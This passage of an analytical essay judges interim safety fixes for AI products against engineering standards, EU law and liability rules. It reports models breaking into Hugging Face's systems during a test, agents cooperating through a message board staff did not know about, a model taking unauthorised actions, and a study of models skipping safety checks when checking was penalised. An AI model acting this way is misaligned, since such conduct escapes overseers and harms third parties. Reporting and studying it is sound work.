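Guide 51 allows guards only where a safer design is not reasonably possible. "Reasonably" is hard to apply. *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*, an article in the engineering trade magazine *In Compliance*, says that neither the standards nor the law explains when a redesign costs too much. It suggests checking whether competitors meet the relevant safety standards or exceed them. This comparison is often the quickest evidence an outsider can get, and it counted against both Autopilot and Grok.

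The article also describes a warning that may well have been enough. In the 1970s, small children were crawling into electrical transformer boxes left unlocked. The manufacturers could not remove the high voltage, seal out repair crews, or cut power to the neighbourhood whenever a door opened. They made the boxes harder to open and added a label meant to frighten children and alert parents. The writer knows of no child hurt by a box with the label since the early 1980s. This is weak evidence about the label, because the boxes also became harder to open and the writer has defended manufacturers in court. But the manufacturers had considered the alternatives and could explain why each would fail.

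Makers of gas water heaters found a better design only after trying warnings. Vapour from spilled petrol could reach the pilot light and explode, so the industry put labels on heaters and petrol cans and ran an education campaign. Four years later it also decided to enclose the pilot light and move it higher. The whole effort took 17 years.

A measure that is infeasible this week can become feasible in three months, so a developer should reassess feasibility more than once. It should also consider restricting the system's use as an alternative. Redesigning the 737 MAX took two years, but the FAA could have grounded the aircraft on any day.

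### How much risk remains, and how much is acceptable?

IEC's *Guidelines for safety related risk assessment and risk reduction* (2010), or Guide 116, applies Guide 51 to low-voltage electrical equipment. It distinguishes the risk reduction necessary to reach a tolerable level from the actual reduction the measures achieve. A fix is enough when the actual reduction is at least as large as the necessary one. The tolerable level depends on how severe the harm is and on how many people are exposed, how often and for how long.

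An invented example shows why the level has to be set first. Suppose people have 50 million conversations a day with a chatbot and 1 in 10,000 leads to harm, which makes 5,000 harms a day. The developer adds a filter that prevents 90 per cent of these harms, leaving 500, and a warning that prevents a fifth of the rest, leaving 400. Meanwhile, the developer works on a redesign that would cut the hazard to 1 in 200,000 conversations.

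| Measures in place | Harms per day | Reduction | Harms over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | – | 450,000 |
| Filter | 500 | 90% | 45,000 |
| Filter and warning | 400 | 92% | 36,000 |
| Redesign alone | 250 | 95% | 22,500 |
| Redesign, filter and warning | 20 | 99.6% | 1,800 |

Even a 92 per cent reduction can be too small. If the developer had decided beforehand that it could tolerate at most 100 harms a day, harms would have to fall by 98 per cent. The stop-gap and the redesign would each miss that level by a wide margin on their own, and only the combination would meet it.

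Even the combination could let through more than estimated, because the redesign may remove mostly the obvious cases, which the filter would have caught anyway, and leave the subtle ones. If the filter stopped only half of what remained, the total would be 100 a day, which only just meets the limit. The estimate for the stop-gap depends just as much on its assumptions. If people rephrased their requests and the filter stopped 80 per cent instead of 90, the daily total with the warning would double to 800. If users ignored the warning, as they seem to ignore the standing notice in ChatGPT, the total would be 500 with the original filter.

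The developer could also switch off part of the product instead of waiting or withdrawing all of it. Suppose 80 per cent of the remaining harms came from one feature, such as long-term memory. Switching that feature off during the redesign would cut the total from 400 a day to 80, which is below the limit.

The severity of each harm matters more than any of these percentages. In a service of this size, 400 wasted afternoons a day might be tolerable, but 400 medical emergencies would not be.

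Of the organisations in these cases, only the FAA is known to have compared an estimate of the remaining risk with a limit set in advance. But it had never measured how often crews would fail. Setting a limit in advance is useful only if someone also measures the main inputs to the estimate.

### Who tested the fix, and on what?

ISO/IEC say that safety standards should include guidance on validating protective measures, which means testing whether they work and documenting the result. They do not say that outsiders must do the testing, but the cases suggest that outsiders should, since people with no stake in the result ran several of the most informative tests. Reuters reporters showed that Grok still undressed people, and a non-profit found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents mostly failed to arrive. Tesla's answers to the regulator about its Autopilot update, by contrast, are confidential.

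Testers need to try the prompt in the original complaint and enough variants of it. In the invented example, the developer would need about 600,000 randomly chosen conversations with no harmful ones to show with 95 per cent confidence that the redesign had met its target of 1 in 200,000. A team that tried 1,000 prompts and found nothing wrong could rule out only rates above about 1 in 330. Testers can find faults in far fewer attempts by using deliberately difficult prompts, but the results don't show how often the system fails in everyday use.

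Somebody also has to look for the evidence, and this is less likely when looking carries a penalty. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this on AI models that had to decide whether to deploy a system. In one experiment, all four models always consulted the safety records when doing so carried no penalty or obligations. When consulting them meant losing 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful deployment, the share of cases in which they looked fell to between 18 and 72 per cent.

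In the main experiment, models that found a problem could halt, proceed or apply a partial mitigation. Three of the four models, when they chose partial mitigation, mostly gave reasons that acknowledged the concern without resolving it. Another model classified those reasons, so the proportions are approximate. The experiment tested AI models, not companies, but developers who let models help with release decisions should require the safety check.

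### Attention, off switches and other routes

The contents of Guide 116 list three criteria for judging protective measures that apply directly to AI: how reliable they are, whether people can defeat or get round them, and whether someone can maintain them. A simple way to start is to ask what happens if the user does nothing. Tesla's setting against accidental cancellation of Autosteer was off by default in existing cars, so most owners who did nothing got no benefit from it. By contrast, a spending cap on an AI agent works even when the user is not paying attention.

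People often disable a guard because it gets in the way of legitimate work. In Compliance describes chain saws with a tip guard that kept the saw from kicking back into the user's face. Users had to remove the guard to make certain cuts, and they often didn't put it back. Similarly, if a filter blocks too many honest questions, users can move to another product or to an open model with no filter, and the filter's measured block rate will not show that they have left.

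Other routes to the same hazard are easier to check, because the developer can list them. For a chatbot, these include the app, the website, the interface for software developers, older versions still in service, and products that other companies have built on the model. The developer has to run the same tests on each. Testing only the main route would have made X's limits on Grok and OpenAI's block on certain names look complete.

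### Does the fix cause new harm?

Guide 51 warns that a measure against one risk should not create another intolerable risk. Several fixes for AI products had such side effects. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter diverted requests to an older model that attackers could hijack more easily, and withdrawing GPT-4o took away something some lonely people depended on.

The most common side effect is blocking harmless requests, and a redesign can change whether that is worth accepting. Suppose the filter in the invented example wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000, or about 50,000 a day. Before the redesign, it stops 4,500 harms a day, so it blocks about 11 harmless conversations for every harm it prevents. After the redesign, it stops 225 of the remaining 250 harms a day and blocks about 220 harmless conversations for each one it prevents. That may still be worth accepting if the harm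 is grave, but the developer should decide again whether to keep the filter.

### An end date and a trigger

Google's block on the gorilla label and the FAA's instructions for the 737 MAX were both meant to be temporary, but neither organisation had publicly committed to anything that would have forced a new decision.

A useful commitment includes a date, a measurement, and what happens if nobody acts. The developer in the example could announce that the stop-gap will last 90 days and commit to switching off the riskiest feature if the redesign isn't ready by then, or sooner if the measured harms exceed 600 a day for a week. If the redesign came 90 days late and the developer just extended the stop-gap, another 36,000 harms would occur, compared with 1,800 if the redesign had arrived on time and worked alongside the filter and warning.

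Deadlines can push engineers to release a redesign before it is ready. The FAA's wider review of the 737 MAX took many months, and a rushed review might have missed the second possible failure. So if a redesign isn't ready by the deadline, the default should be to restrict the product rather than release an untested replacement.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped some of its own work in the summer of 2026, in response to a hazard in models it had not yet released. During an internal test, several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response:

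1. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.
2. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards and penalties, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause it hardened and attacked its own test environments and extended its monitoring.
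3. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved.
4. It kept many tasks involving an upcoming model, Astra, on hold until they met stricter security rules, because it had determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI also set a rule for pausing future activity. If its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The FAA had taken the opposite approach to grounding the 737 MAX. OpenAI's monitoring requires computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the models it covers.

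The pause does less well on the other tests. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run, but it did not say how much would be enough. TechSpot (2026) noted that the company never said when the slowdown began or would end. The earlier monitoring had also missed some routes, because OpenAI concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had cooperated for months through a message board that staff did not know about. Fortune added that the new measures were hard to judge without a full technical report, which OpenAI had promised but not yet released.

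Anthropic similarly paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, Fortune (2026) reported in September. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models run. It also agreed to an independent review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies' pauses were partial, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August that neither was stopping development altogether.

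Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposed AI rules do not address what it takes to create powerful AI safely. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this criticism, since a check that begins when a product goes on sale would have come too late. The criticism applies less to Guide 51 than to many laws, because the guide covers risks from a product's design and production as well as its use.

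### What the law requires after release

The EU's AI Act turns several of these tests into legal duties, though most of these duties do not apply yet. Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers to keep the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, at a level "judged to be acceptable". Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and use other controls for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds defined in advance, but the Act does not set those thresholds.

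VDE, a German engineering association, reads Article 9 as setting no order of priority among the measures. But the article seems to set at least a partial order, since it reserves the other controls for risks that cannot be eliminated. VDE also says that EN 18228, a European standard for AI, uses the same three steps as Guide 51.

According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system it has released breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". If the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities. Article 20 sets no time limit for interim measures.

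Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that legislators postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard had appeared by then. Few of the products in the table would fall under these articles, because general chatbots are not usually high-risk systems, and cars and aircraft have their own safety legislation.

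Under the Act's new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent, or child abuse material, the quality of a fix can already determine whether a system is banned. If such material is not a system's purpose but is a foreseeable and reproducible result, the ban applies only if the system lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct reported misuse (wording reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider therefore has to respond to complaints as well as test before release.

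The final text accepts "other safeguards" and does not require them to be inside the model, so a filter could be enough if it worked reliably on every route. This is more flexible than the rule Euronews (2026) reported in May, under which developers would have to build permanent safety blocks into their core software. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated decisions, had argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when someone else jailbreaks the system. The final wording partly reflects that concern, but courts will have to decide how often a safeguard can fail and still count as reliable.

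The EU's new product liability directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). An injured person must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive's recitals, on EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treat software as a product even when a company supplies it over the internet, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards* explains that warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

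The rule on updates may matter most for fixes after release. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a German-language guide for small businesses, explains that a manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable both for a faulty update and for failing to provide a security update.

Under the directive, a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), so a customer whose hijacked agent emptied a bank account would need another legal basis for a claim. The rules may also take effect later in some countries than in others. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were divided over whether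 to revive separate liability rules for AI.

American law has a similar rule about warnings. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by legal scholars that courts often follow, says that warnings do not replace a reasonably safe design. A manufacturer must adopt a safer design if it reasonably can and a warning would leave significant risk. In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), a Massachusetts court held that when a slight design change would prevent a serious injury, a designer could not escape liability "by simply warning of the possible injury". *In Compliance*, which quotes both, adds that neither explains how to apply the rule and that a jury usually decides what was reasonable. A case about an AI system would then depend largely on whether the injured person could point to a better design, which would be easier with Grok than with a browser agent.

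### Should safety be in the design or around the model?

Engineers and AI researchers disagree about where the main protection belongs. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, and that engineers have to design it in from the start. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. The 737 MAX fits this account because its software responded to a false reading exactly as Boeing had programmed it to. Roel Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, has applied Leveson's ideas to AI. On this view, a filter added after a complaint usually comes too late and protects too little. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, drew on safety engineering to criticise AI policy and described the British government's 2023 AI summit as part of a drift towards "safety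 washing".

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of AI, argue instead that defences against misuse must mainly be outside the model, because the model lacks the context to recognise misuse. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary message asking someone to open a link, with only the linked page being malicious. A model that never sees the page would have to refuse to write emails to avoid writing phishing emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites can check the link.

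Neither position assumes that a model is safe on its own, but they differ on how much the developer can know in advance. Tesla decides which roads Autopilot works on, and xAI decides which photographs Grok will edit, so it is realistic to demand safer design in both cases. The developer of a general writing tool can't know what every recipient will do with an email. McDermid and colleagues similarly distinguish safety in a known setting from the safety of a general model.

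Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim. It mainly concerns misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They exclude cases where people rely too much on bad medical or legal advice, for which they accept that studying the model makes sense. They also make an exception for child abuse images, which a model should always refuse to produce. For intimate images of adults, they consider a blanket refusal worthwhile even though the model cannot tell who has consented. Their argument therefore cannot be used to excuse xAI, and it has little bearing on ChatGPT's flattery.

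Their biology example has aged less well than the one about email. They argued that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. This was a stronger reason to rely on outside defences when models mostly supplied information, and it weakens as models become able to help with more of the practical steps.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts many of its points but rejects any blanket rule. It argues that some measures belong in the model, and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Evidence from AI agents supports this view, because the most promising way to protect them against prompt injection is to redesign the rest of the agent and leave the model unchanged.

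The disagreement also affects who pays. Developers bear most of the cost of protection built into the product, but if the protection is elsewhere, email providers, schools, banks and the public have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that outside defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers should bear some of that cost because developers profit from the beneficial uses, but they wrote that the law had no way to make them do so. The EU's liability directive will provide one for injuries from defective products, but it will not make a developer pay for the scanners and extra checks that other people need because of what its model can write.
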